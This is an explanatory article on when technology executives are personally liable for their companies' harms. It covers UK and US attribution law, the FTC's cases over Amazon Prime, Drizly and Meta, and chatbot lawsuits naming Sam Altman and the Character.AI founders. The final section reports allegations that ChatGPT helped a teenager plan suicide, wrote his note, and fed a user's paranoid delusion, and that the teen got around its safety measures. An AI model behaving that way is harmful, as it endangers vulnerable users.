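# Personal liability of technology executives for harms caused by their companies

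## How the law separates a company's liability from its executives' liability

Personal liability is legal responsibility that an individual bears personally, with their own money, career or liberty at stake. When a technology company causes harm, for instance by selling a dangerous product or misusing customers' data, the defendant is usually the company, but sometimes a court or regulator also holds one of its executives liable. An executive is a senior manager or officer, such as a chief executive or finance chief. Directors sit on the board that supervises the executives, and one person often does both jobs. Executives and directors can be held liable under criminal law, the law of civil wrongs (torts), consumer protection law and company law, and most of the grounds for doing so are older than the technology industry.

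### The company as a separate person

The law treats a company as a person, separate from its owners and the people who run it. A company can own property, make contracts and sue, and it is responsible for its own debts. Most large companies also have limited liability, so if the business fails, shareholders can lose what they agreed to invest but owe nothing more.

Neither rule shields executives from liability for their own wrongs. The UK Supreme Court considered this at length in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024). Kashif Ahmed and his sister Bushra were directors of a clothing wholesaler that sold goods under a "Santa Monica Polo Club" logo. The owner of the Beverly Hills Polo Club trade marks sued the company and won. The company later collapsed, but the claim against the Ahmeds continued. They argued that anything they did as directors was the company's act,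 not theirs.

Lord Leggatt, writing for all five judges, called this a fallacy. An act attributed to the company is still the act of the person who did it. An employee who commits a tort at work is liable even though the employer is liable too, and Lord Leggatt saw no reason to treat directors better. Limited liability did not help the Ahmeds either, because it protects people only in their capacity as shareholders. It therefore does not protect a founder from liability for their own conduct in running a company, even if they own much of its stock.

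Holding office is not enough to create liability, however, and the Ahmeds ultimately won. The trial judge had traced £144,192 and £57,007 of their salaries to the infringing sales and ordered them to hand over those sums. The Supreme Court reversed the order because the judge had not found that they knew of any likely confusion between the two brands. The barrister Wilson Leung explains in *Directors' Liability to Third Parties* that a director who procures a tort must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful, even where the company is liable without fault.

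English law limits executives' personal liability in two further ways. A director who gives careless advice on the company's behalf is normally liable for it only if they took on personal responsibility to the person they advised. This limit does not cover deceit, so a director who lies to a bank to get the company paid is liable. An executive who causes the company to break a contract is also not liable for the breach if they acted in good faith and within their authority.

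American courts have also rejected the Ahmeds' argument in criminal cases. *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 report by the US Congressional Research Service, found that statutes exposing a company to prosecution almost never excuse the officers and employees who committed the crime.

### Degrees of fault and standards of proof

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The worst is intent, which means acting in order to bring about the forbidden result, and knowledge comes below it. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, most ordinary US criminal statutes require that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that he or she knew the law. Some regulatory crimes also require that the defendant knew the act was unlawful. If a person deliberately avoids learning the facts, courts can treat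 this "willful blindness" as knowledge.

Recklessness means consciously running a serious and unjustified risk, so prior warnings matter a great deal. Just Security gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour. There had been repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and the state's Supreme Court later held that the charge required awareness of endangering life, not an intent to kill. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, even if the defendant was unaware of the risk. Criminal courts usually require a gross failure. Strict liability applies regardless of fault.

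A company and its executives can be held to different standards of fault for the same event. The Ahmeds' company was strictly liable for infringing the trade marks, while the Ahmeds themselves could be liable only if they acted with knowledge. Distance from the harm also matters in practice. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the car company or its engineers and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

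The kind of case determines how strong the proof must be. The table gives the usual position in Britain and the United States.

| Outcome | Who usually brings the case | Standard of proof | Effect on the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | A public prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, a fine, a criminal record |
| Civil damages | The injured person, or shareholders on the company's behalf | More likely than not | Compensation for the loss |
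| Civil penalty | A regulator | Usually more likely than not | A payment to the state, without a conviction |
| Ban from office | A regulator or government department | Usually more likely than not | Loss of the right to run some or all companies |

English lawyers call the civil standard the balance of probabilities, and Americans call it the preponderance of the evidence. It is much lower than the criminal standard, so an acquitted executive can still lose a damages claim over the same facts. A British court can also ban an unfit director from running any company for two to fifteen years, whereas a US court hearing a securities case can bar a person from serving as an officer or director of a public company, sometimes for life. British criminal courts can add a ban to a sentence.

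### How a person's crime becomes the company's

A company cannot form an intent or be imprisoned, because it has no mind or body, according to the online textbook Open Casebook. The common law once held that companies could not commit crimes. Courts later made it possible to convict a company by attributing to it the state of mind of someone who works for it, though countries differ on whose state of mind counts.

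In the United States, a broad rule called respondeat superior makes a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. The rule began in civil law, and the Supreme Court extended it to crime in 1909 in a case against the New York Central railroad. Under federal law today, the Congressional Research Service explains, the offender may be any employee or agent, however junior, and the act need only be partly for the company's benefit. The company is liable even if it had expressly forbidden the act. Many states set a stricter test for company liability and may require misconduct by senior management.

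England long used a much narrower test, under which only a person who represented the company's "directing mind and will" could make it guilty. Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), a paper by London barristers, traces the test to *Tesco v Nattrass*, an early 1970s case about a supermarket that advertised cut-price washing powder when only full-price packs were on the shelf. The House of Lords held that a store manager was too junior for his failings to count as Tesco's. In practice, the test reached only board members, according to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) by the law firm Slaughter and May.

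Sometimes even a company's most senior executives did not count as its directing mind. In 2018 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud in England, tried to hold Barclays bank criminally liable for arrangements with Qatari investors that it alleged were a sham. The accused included the chief executive and the finance director. The court ruled that neither was the bank's directing mind for this purpose, because the board had not given them full authority to do the deal. The bank did not stand trial, and the executives who did were acquitted.

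The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, set out the objections to the test in 2022. The test worked best against small firms, where one or two people clearly make all the decisions. Its results were hard to predict. It also rewarded bad governance, because a board could lower the company's risk of conviction by keeping itself uninformed.

Parliament has since added a wider test beside the old one, first for economic crimes in 2023 and then for every crime. The directing-mind test survives, though Red Lion Chambers doubts that prosecutors will keep using it. The current version of the wider test, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has applied since 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits any offence while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title,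 who plays a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, or in running them. The section does not apply if all the conduct took place abroad and the organisation would have committed no offence by doing the same thing itself.

The company can be guilty even if it did not give the manager permission to commit a crime. Benson, Good and colleagues (2026), in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026*, give the example of a finance chief who makes false statements about the accounts. Making statements about the accounts is part of the job, so the company is guilty too. The wider list of offences matters more for technology companies. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, another law-firm briefing, points to unlawfully obtaining personal data and unauthorised access to computers, for example when a manager orders staff to spy on a competitor.

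Section 250 makes a company liable only for crimes by senior managers, whereas US federal law covers crimes by any employee. But unlike the US rule, it does not require that the crime was meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May notes the odd result that a company could in principle be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole the company's own money. Having good compliance procedures is not a defence. The section's outer limit is uncertain, and two witnesses asked Parliament whether it would cover a manager's dangerous driving between meetings.

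No court has yet had to answer such questions. The 2023 version defined a senior manager the same way, and as of July 2026 Red Lion Chambers knew of no case under it.

### Why section 250 is not a rule of personal liability

All these rules attribute a person's guilt to the company. An executive's personal liability depends instead on whether the executive broke the law or is legally responsible for what the company did. Section 250 creates no new offence for managers, so it does not criminalise anything a manager could lawfully do before. The law firm Travers Smith points out that, for deaths caused by gross negligence, the prosecution must still prove manslaughter against the individual manager before the crime can be attributed to the company.

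Commentary often mistakes this rule about organisations' liability for one about senior managers' liability. VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, published an article entitled *Senior managers to be liable for all criminal offences*. The law firm Wilson Browne's notice *Corporate Crime and Senior Manager Liability* announced a "direct personal and organisational risk for senior managers". TLT's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has "Expansion of senior manager criminal liability" in its title, though its text correctly describes a rule about organisations. The government's aim, according to its factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), was to make corporate criminal liability fit large, complex companies.

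Section 250 may still affect managers indirectly. A company that shares its manager's guilt must also defend itself, and the lawyers at the Red Lion Chambers meeting expected more conflicts of interest between employer and employee during investigations. They also discussed the many British regulatory laws that make an officer guilty of a company's offence if it was committed with the officer's consent or connivance, or in some cases through the officer's neglect. If section 250 makes companies guilty of more offences, these laws could in principle expose a second executive to prosecution for agreeing to what the first one did. The lawyers did not settle whether prosecutions of individuals would increase. Other British laws, including the Online Safety Act, create offences that apply directly to named managers.

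### One product launch and four claims

Suppose a company is about to sell a heater that customers control through an app. An engineer emails the chief executive to warn that a software fault can stop the heater from switching off. The chief executive reads the email and launches the heater on schedule, with advertisements that call it safe. A fire kills one customer and burns another, and the company's shares fall.

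- A prosecutor bringing a charge of reckless homicide would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the chief executive knew of a serious risk to life, consciously disregarded it and so caused the death.
- A consumer regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, seeking an order against the chief executive, would have to show that the advertising was deceptive and that he or she took part in it or had the authority to control it.
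- The burned customer would have to show that the chief executive personally directed or approved the careless launch, knowing the facts that made it wrongful, and that the launch caused the injury.
- A shareholder suing on the company's behalf would have to show that the chief executive broke a duty owed to the company, for example by ignoring the warning in bad faith, and that the company lost money as a result.

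The prosecutor has the hardest task. Indiana once charged Ford, but none of its executives, with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. The shareholder's claim would be stronger if the chief executive had hidden the email from the board. In the UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)*, a director who had deceived his board lost his appeal against a finding that he had breached his duty to act in good faith.

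If the email never got past a product manager, the prosecutor could not prove conscious disregard, and the burned customer would struggle for the same reason. For food, drugs and a few other regulated products, however, the American responsible corporate officer doctrine lets a prosecutor win a conviction without proving knowledge. The regulator could still rely on the chief executive's authority over the advertising. The shareholder would have to argue instead that the chief executive had never set up a system to bring such warnings to the top of the company.

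## Taking part in the wrong: civil liability of executives at Amazon, Meta and Drizly

The most direct way to hold an executive liable for a company's wrong is to prove that he or she took part in it by committing the wrongful act, ordering it or approving it. Lawyers call this personal participation, and it makes the executive liable alongside the company. Injured customers usually have to rely on it when they sue a technology chief by name, as in recent suits against Sam Altman of OpenAI. The US Federal Trade Commission has an easier task, because the law it enforces also covers executives who knew about a deceptive practice and had the power to stop it.

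### Personal participation and piercing the corporate veil

Personal participation is different from piercing the corporate veil, though people often confuse the two. A court that pierces the veil disregards the company's separate legal personality and makes its shareholders pay its debts. Courts usually do this only where the shareholders abused the company, for example by mixing its money with their own or stripping out its assets to cheat creditors. Those shareholders may then owe everything the company owes, even if they took no part in the particular wrong.

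Under personal participation, a salaried manager at a well-run public company can be liable, but only for a wrong he or she took part in. The manager need not own shares or have abused the company. If the heater company described earlier kept proper accounts and could pay its debts, no court would pierce its veil, but the burned customer could still sue its chief executive.

Veil piercing matters little at the largest technology companies, which can pay their own debts and have many thousands of shareholders. Commentary on executives' liability still invokes the veil. For example, the law firm Orrick, in *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025), warned that the veil may protect executives less than many had assumed. The ruling it discussed concerned what two managers controlled and knew, and did not pierce Amazon's veil.

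### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Private citizens cannot sue under that law. When a company breaks it, the FTC can also obtain an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against an individual who participated directly in the practice or had the authority to control it.

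To make the executive pay money back to customers, the FTC must also prove a guilty state of mind. It is enough that the executive knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to whether the company's statements were true, or knew that fraud was highly probable and deliberately avoided the truth. The FTC does not have to show that the executive intended to defraud anyone, and deep involvement in a scheme can itself prove the necessary knowledge.

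Civil penalties, which go to the government, have a further requirement about knowledge of the law.

| What the FTC wants | What it must prove about the executive |
|---|---|
| An injunction | Direct participation in the practice, or authority to control it |
| Refunds for customers | Participation or authority, plus knowledge, reckless indifference or deliberate avoidance of the truth |
| A civil penalty for breaking a rule | That the executive knew, or a reasonable person would have known, that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it |

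An executive who reasonably misunderstood the law may therefore have a defence to a penalty.

For decades the FTC used these powers mainly against the heads of small firms, where one person often made every important decision. Large companies spread decisions over many layers of management, which makes it harder to connect a practice to one executive. The law firm ZwillGen, in *FTC Take Note* (2024), says the move towards larger companies began under the first Trump administration and sped up under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden. The agency began routinely asking companies under investigation who was responsible for particular decisions, and Amazon's answer later became evidence against two of its managers.

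### The ruling against two Amazon Prime executives

In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon and three of its executives over Prime, the company's subscription for faster delivery and other benefits. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of customers without their consent and then made it hard for them to cancel. On 17 September 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington decided part of the case before trial.

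Amazon showed customers the Prime offer while they were paying for something else. In one version of the page, customers could continue without joining only by clicking a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Clicking an orange button that offered free same-day delivery enrolled customers in Prime, even if they then abandoned the purchase. To cancel online, members had to confirm their decision on three successive pages, a process Amazon internally called Iliad.

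The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 sets three conditions for selling subscriptions that renew automatically. The seller must clearly disclose the terms before taking the customer's billing details, obtain informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Judge Chun held that Amazon had broken the first condition by collecting billing details before showing the terms of Prime. Both sides had enough evidence to require a trial on whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancellation was simple.

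Neil Lindsay ran Prime and its marketing from February 2017 until November 2021. Jamil Ghani had been the vice president in charge of Prime since October 2019. Amazon had told the FTC that they were among the people "most responsible for any decisions" about enrolment and cancellation. The judge found that this and similar statements by the company established their authority.

The evidence of what the two executives knew came largely from internal documents. Lindsay knew that changing the enrolment button reduced the number of people who joined by accident. A team that tested Prime's pages sent Ghani a memorandum acknowledging that some members had not realised they were signing up. Both men received a long memorandum on problems with enrolment and cancellation. Judge Chun concluded that no reasonable jury could clear them of personal liability for whatever violations the FTC proved against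 Amazon. Lindsay's liability ran from 2017 and Ghani's from October 2019.

The executives had three main defences:

- They said they had not believed the pages were deceptive. The judge replied that the FTC did not have to prove such a belief. He gave little weight to their later testimony that they had not meant to break the law, because nothing else in the evidence supported it.
- They said that authority over Prime was spread across many teams. The judge held that an executive can be liable without having sole control.
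- They said that Amazon had designed the system before they took charge. The judge refused to let managers escape liability for a practice they had controlled for years merely because someone else had started it.

The last point matters most for large companies, where managers often change jobs and take over products others built. Under this reasoning, a new manager who learns of a deceptive feature and keeps it can become liable.

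The case against the third executive, Russell Grandinetti, was less clear. He had to attend a meeting in March 2019 about customers who joined Prime unknowingly, and he later gave staff "guidance" that they understood they had to follow. But Prime did not report to him directly until 2021, and his role covered about 30,000 people. FTC lawyers questioned him under oath but asked nothing that would have shown he helped decide how cancellation worked. Judge Chun left his liability to a jury because he found that a jury could decide either way. Orrick's claim that there was no evidence of Grandinetti's involvement in the disputed decisions therefore goes too far.

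The ruling also did not settle whether the individuals owed civil penalties. The memoranda showed that Lindsay and Ghani knew customers were joining by accident, but a penalty would also have depended on whether they knew, or should have known, that the law prohibited what Amazon was doing. The judge thought the evidence on that question was strong enough to go to trial.

According to Orrick, this appears to be the first time a court held executives of a large public company personally liable for the company's breaches of consumer protection law. The ruling is limited as a precedent because a single trial judge made it, other courts do not have to follow it, and the settlement eight days later ended any chance of an appeal.

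### What Amazon paid and what the executives accepted

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty, which the FTC described as its largest for breaking one of its rules. The agency estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million customers.

Lindsay and Ghani paid none of the settlement money. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), which Judge Chun signed on 25 September, enters both money judgments against Amazon alone. Before the settlement, the two men had faced claims for refunds and penalties, though the FTC had stopped seeking compensation from them for harm that occurred before 21 June 2020.

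The two Amazon executives accepted an injunction instead. One provision names them and forbids them to sell Prime without clearly disclosing its terms before taking billing details. The provisions on consent and cancellation apply to Amazon's officers and employees generally. The two men also had to acknowledge the order under penalty of perjury and must tell the FTC if they file for bankruptcy. The order binds Amazon for ten years and the two executives for three.

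These duties cover only the US version of Prime and any programme that succeeds it, so they would have little effect on either man at another company. Lindsay had already moved to Amazon's health business, outside the Prime organisation. The order does not bar either man from holding a senior job.

Neither man admitted the FTC's allegations. Amazon said after the settlement that it and its executives had "always followed the law", according to Fortune (2025). The order includes the judge's finding that Lindsay and Ghani had authority to control the Prime pages, but not his conclusion that no reasonable jury could clear them of personal liability. Grandinetti did not sign the settlement, and Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reported that he was dismissed from the case.

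The FTC won its argument about personal liability in court but collected no money from the individuals. The ruling may have given the agency leverage, because a trial would have exposed two senior managers to personal judgments. Government lawyers kept naming executives as defendants. On 29 September 2025, the US Justice Department sued the app company Iconic Hearts and its chief executive on similar allegations.

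### Drizly's chief executive and the order that follows him

The FTC had obtained a more lasting obligation from James Cory Rellas, co-founder and chief executive of Drizly, a much smaller company that ran an online marketplace for alcohol. In July 2020 a hacker stole information about 2.5 million Drizly customers, and some of it later appeared for sale on criminal forums. The FTC brought a case against both the company and Rellas.

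The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC* alleges basic security failures. In 2018 Drizly gave an executive access to its stored code for a one-day programming event and never withdrew it. The executive protected his account with a seven-character password that he had used elsewhere. A hacker got into the account with login details from an unrelated breach and found the keys to Drizly's customer database stored alongside the code. Drizly had been warned of the risk, because in 2018 an employee had exposed similar keys and outsiders had used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency.

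The FTC alleged that Rellas neither put reasonable security in place nor properly delegated the job. He had hired senior executives for finance, legal affairs, marketing, human resources and other functions, but none to take charge of protecting customers' data. The FTC did not allege that he chose the weak password or left the keys in the code. The alleged wrong lay in how he organised the company, which makes this a broader idea of responsibility than personal participation in tort law.

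Rellas settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued its final order in January 2023. He paid nothing, but for ten years he has duties at any other business that handles data on at least 25,000 consumers if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security. He must ensure that each such business has a full information security programme within 180 days, with tests for weaknesses every four months and a simulated attack at least once a year.

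Uber bought Drizly in 2021 and closed the service in 2024, but Rellas's personal duties last until January 2033. Lindsay's and Ghani's duties end in 2028 and concern a single Amazon product.

All four commissioners voted for the Drizly order, but Christine Wilson, a Republican, objected to including Rellas. CyberScoop reported that she expected the chief executives of most large companies to know little about the practices the FTC investigates. Her objection has some force at a company the size of Amazon, where the FTC pursued the managers who ran Prime rather than the chief executive. It is weaker for Drizly, which had just over 360 employees and had already suffered a security incident of the same kind. Because Rellas settled, no court decided whether failing to hire a security chief was enough to make him liable.

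### Facebook's $5 billion order and its chief executive

In July 2019, Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had broken an earlier FTC order by misleading users about their control over their personal data. The FTC's case named only the company as a defendant, and not Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder. Shareholders later tried to recover the $5 billion from the company's directors and officers.

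The FTC's order did give Zuckerberg personal duties. Every quarter he must certify to the agency that the company's privacy programme complies with the order, and once a year that the company complies with the order as a whole. Designated compliance officers must independently make the same certifications. A false certification can expose the signer to civil and criminal penalties. The settlement also required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board, to limit Zuckerberg's control over decisions about users' privacy.

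The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two, with two Democrats dissenting. Rohit Chopra objected that the settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from claims over past conduct even though the FTC had not fully investigated their part in it. He also thought it did not change the business model that had given Facebook a reason to break the rules. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg, and thought it already had enough evidence to name him.

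The majority, including Wilson, replied that the settlement secured more than the FTC was likely to win in court, and years sooner. They thought the certifications and the new committee already made Zuckerberg accountable.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The certifications cover future conduct. If Zuckerberg signs one that he knows is false, prosecutors can charge him for the false statement without having to prove that he directed a privacy violation. They impose no liability for what happened before 2019, and there the dissenters had a reasonable case under the FTC's test, at least for an injunction, since few executives have more authority over their company than Zuckerberg. It would have been harder to prove that he had the knowledge needed for a money judgment, and because of the settlement, no court considered the question.

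### Why a federal judge dismissed the claims against Zuckerberg

Families later tried to hold Zuckerberg liable under tort law and failed twice. Their claims were part of a federal proceeding in Oakland, California, in which young people, school districts and states accuse social media companies of designing products that children use compulsively. Only 25 of the hundreds of cases named Zuckerberg. They accused him, under the laws of 13 states, of concealing and misrepresenting the dangers of Facebook and Instagram.

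Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first dismissed the claims in April 2024 (*Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The plaintiffs had told her they were suing over what Zuckerberg left unsaid, not over false statements. Silence is generally unlawful only if a person has a duty to speak, which normally arises between parties to a transaction or in a relationship of special trust.

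The plaintiffs argued that Zuckerberg owed them a duty of disclosure because he knew far more than they did about the risks, had spoken publicly about safety while telling only part of the story, and was the trusted public face of the company. The judge rejected all three arguments. None of the plaintiffs claimed to have dealt with Zuckerberg personally. She reasoned that if fame were enough, any well-known person could owe this duty to the whole public.

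The judge let the plaintiffs try again on the theory that Zuckerberg personally took part in Meta's wrongdoing. Meta might have owed its users a duty that Zuckerberg did not, and an officer who takes part in a company's breach can be liable for it. At a hearing in July she seemed receptive, observing that many chief executives are hands-off but "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them" (Atkins, 2024, *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*).

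On 7 November 2024 she dismissed the revised claims too. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the plaintiffs called Zuckerberg the "guiding spirit" of the concealment. They pointed to his control of Meta's shares and of important design decisions. They alleged that he knew of research linking the platforms to girls' worries about their bodies, and that he refused resources for child safety. They also alleged that in 2020 he stopped a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts and academic research favoured the ban.

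The judge accepted that this described control, but the wrong at issue was concealment. According to ZwillGen, the plaintiffs had to show that Zuckerberg "directed, sanctioned, or participated" in hiding the information. They identified no occasion when he told an employee to suppress a study or withhold a warning. His decisions to allow the filters and refuse money for safety were about the product and the budget, not about hiding information. The judge said that treating general control as participation would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation".

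The plaintiffs therefore lost in large part because of the claims they chose. The master complaint contained 15 theories of liability, including some about how the companies had designed their products, but the plaintiffs in the 25 cases sued Zuckerberg only for concealment and misrepresentation. If they had sued him over the filters themselves, his alleged decision to permit them would have been much closer to the wrongful act.

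The dismissal was also based on the plaintiffs' allegations, before anyone had proved or disproved them. According to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*, the judge wrote that later evidence might show Zuckerberg was more active in the alleged concealment. To keep him in the lawsuit, the plaintiffs needed details of private instructions inside the company, a common difficulty in such cases.

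In an article criticising the FTC's pursuit of executives, ZwillGen called the agency's test "very similar" to the one that protected Zuckerberg and predicted that his victory would make the agency's cases harder. But the tests treat authority differently, and that difference decided both his case and the Amazon case. Authority to control a practice satisfies the first half of the FTC's test, but it was not enough to make Zuckerberg liable under the state tort laws in his case. Ten months later, Judge Chun held Lindsay and Ghani liable based on their authority and what they had been told, without finding that either had ordered anyone to deceive a customer.

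### The 2026 trials against Meta

Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026, and no individual was a defendant in either. In Santa Fe, a jury found that the company had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms, and set civil penalties of $375 million. The state had also sued Zuckerberg, but he was no longer a defendant when the trial began.

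A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it to punish the companies. Zuckerberg testified in person, but only as a witness. The jurors could consider his decisions in judging Meta's conduct, but they could not order him to pay.

The states' joint federal case, also before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, is likewise against Meta and not its chief executive. It was the families who lost claims against Zuckerberg in 2024, although Courthouse News mistakenly reported that 33 states had. In the spring of 2026 the states' case was still being prepared for trial. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found factual disputes over whether Meta has to comply with the federal law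 on children's online privacy, and left them unresolved.

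## Lawsuits that name the heads of AI companies

Since 2024, bereaved families and several governments have sued the heads of AI companies over deaths and other harm linked to chatbots. The most frequent target is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The families who sued Mark Zuckerberg lost because they could not identify anything he had personally done to hide Meta's research. Plaintiffs suing Altman try to avoid that problem by alleging that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test a new model. No court appears to have decided whether he did so, or whether it would make him personally liable.

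### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which made the app, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, where the two men had built chatbots before leaving in 2021. Garcia alleged that they started their own company to release technology that Google had considered too risky.

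The founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, replied that the court had no personal jurisdiction over them, meaning no power to decide claims against them. A company that offers an app to people in a state can usually be sued there, but its executives need their own connection to the state, and the founders had worked in California. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims against the company to proceed. She postponed a final decision on jurisdiction over the founders so that Garcia could gather evidence on the question.

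That question was never answered. In January 2026 Garcia told the court that she had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. The terms are confidential, so it is not clear whether either founder paid anything himself.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discussed his plans with him at length and wrote him a suicide note. Altman lives in California, so he cannot argue that the court lacks jurisdiction over him, as Shazeer and De Freitas did in Florida.

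The Raines accuse Altman of rushing out GPT-4o, the model their son used, and of personally overruling staff who asked for more safety testing. Other plaintiffs made similar claims in seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman, filed in California in November 2025. A month later, the estate of a woman killed by her son filed another. ChatGPT had encouraged the son's belief that she was spying on him.

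OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. This defence is mainly about causation and would protect Altman as much as the company. Florida relied on the Raines' complaint in June 2026 but cited no ruling in their case, and the court hearing that case appears not to have ruled on whether Altman himself is liable.

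### What Florida says Altman did

Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, called it the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit", according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, nine of them against both Altman and the company. Four of those nine come under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which bans unfair, unconscionable and deceptive business practices. The other five are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

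Much of the complaint describes what ChatGPT told its users. It makes fewer allegations about Altman's own conduct, and those allegations differ in how much they could prove.

| What Florida alleges about Altman | How it bears on his liability |
|---|---|
| He personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production | Shows authority over the product, but does not tie him to a particular harmful feature |
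| He overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | Would make him a participant in releasing a poorly tested product |
| In December 2022 he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, though it had not approved some of them | Suggests he was careless or dishonest about safety reviews, but he was speaking to directors and not to customers |
| In 2023 he said a model needed no safety review because of legal advice, which puzzled the company's top lawyer | Suggests he was willing to skip reviews, but concerns a different launch |
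| He promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Is a public claim of his own, but about ability and not safety |
| He said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world | Shows that he knew of dangers in general, but is the opposite of a safety assurance |

The complaint also recounts disputes at Altman's earlier employers and quotes colleagues who called him a liar. These passages may damage his reputation, but American courts generally do not let a party use someone's past behaviour to prove that he acted the same way again.

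The claim about GPT-4o is therefore the most important. Florida says OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release an updated model that spring. It says OpenAI then moved its own launch to the day before Google's and tested the model for one week, although proper testing would have taken months. A team responsible for checking catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". The complaint says "Altman personally overruled" safety staff when they asked for more time.

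Florida cites no document or witness for that sentence. The complaint follows it with an employee's remark that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, but the remark does not mention Altman. To prove the allegation, the state will need emails or testimony showing who asked for a delay, what risks they described and what Altman replied.

Most of the safety promises quoted in the complaint came from OpenAI's website and social media accounts. One post said that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but Florida does not identify Altman as its author or show that he approved it. This may explain why fraudulent misrepresentation is the only claim that does not name him. The state does accuse him of deception under its consumer protection statute, a claim that is easier to prove than fraud.

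### Penalties and the problem of jurisdiction

Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the statute. A violation is wilful if the defendant knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to show that Altman knew he was breaking the law. It is also seeking damages, including triple and punitive damages, and court orders to change how OpenAI handles children's data and warns users.

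The complaint seeks these sums from the defendants together and does not specify Altman's share or how to count violations. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, and if a court counted each user as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion for every million users. A court would be unlikely to order an individual to pay anything close to that, but because the total could grow so large, a penalty that looks small per violation can matter in settlement talks.

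Florida must first show that its courts have power over Altman, a Californian. It argues in its complaint that they do because he took part in, directed or approved conduct that reached Florida. Altman has a serious objection under *Doe v. Thompson* (1993). In that case, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the head of the company behind the 7-Eleven shops could not be sued in Florida over an assault at one of them, because everything he had done was part of his job and took place outside the state. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Florida accuses Altman of acting wilfully and deceptively, but it left him out of its fraud claim, which may make the exception harder to use.

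Florida is also pursuing a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a man who shot and killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The Florida Attorney General said the investigation was still under way at the time of the civil suit. Altman has not been charged, and a civil complaint is not evidence that he committed a crime.

### The Texas suit

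Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October 2026 in Collin County, near Dallas. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) says the suit "seeks to hold founder and CEO Sam Altman personally liable" and calls this an unusual move. Texas relies on two state laws, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, which requires online services to protect children and give their parents certain controls.

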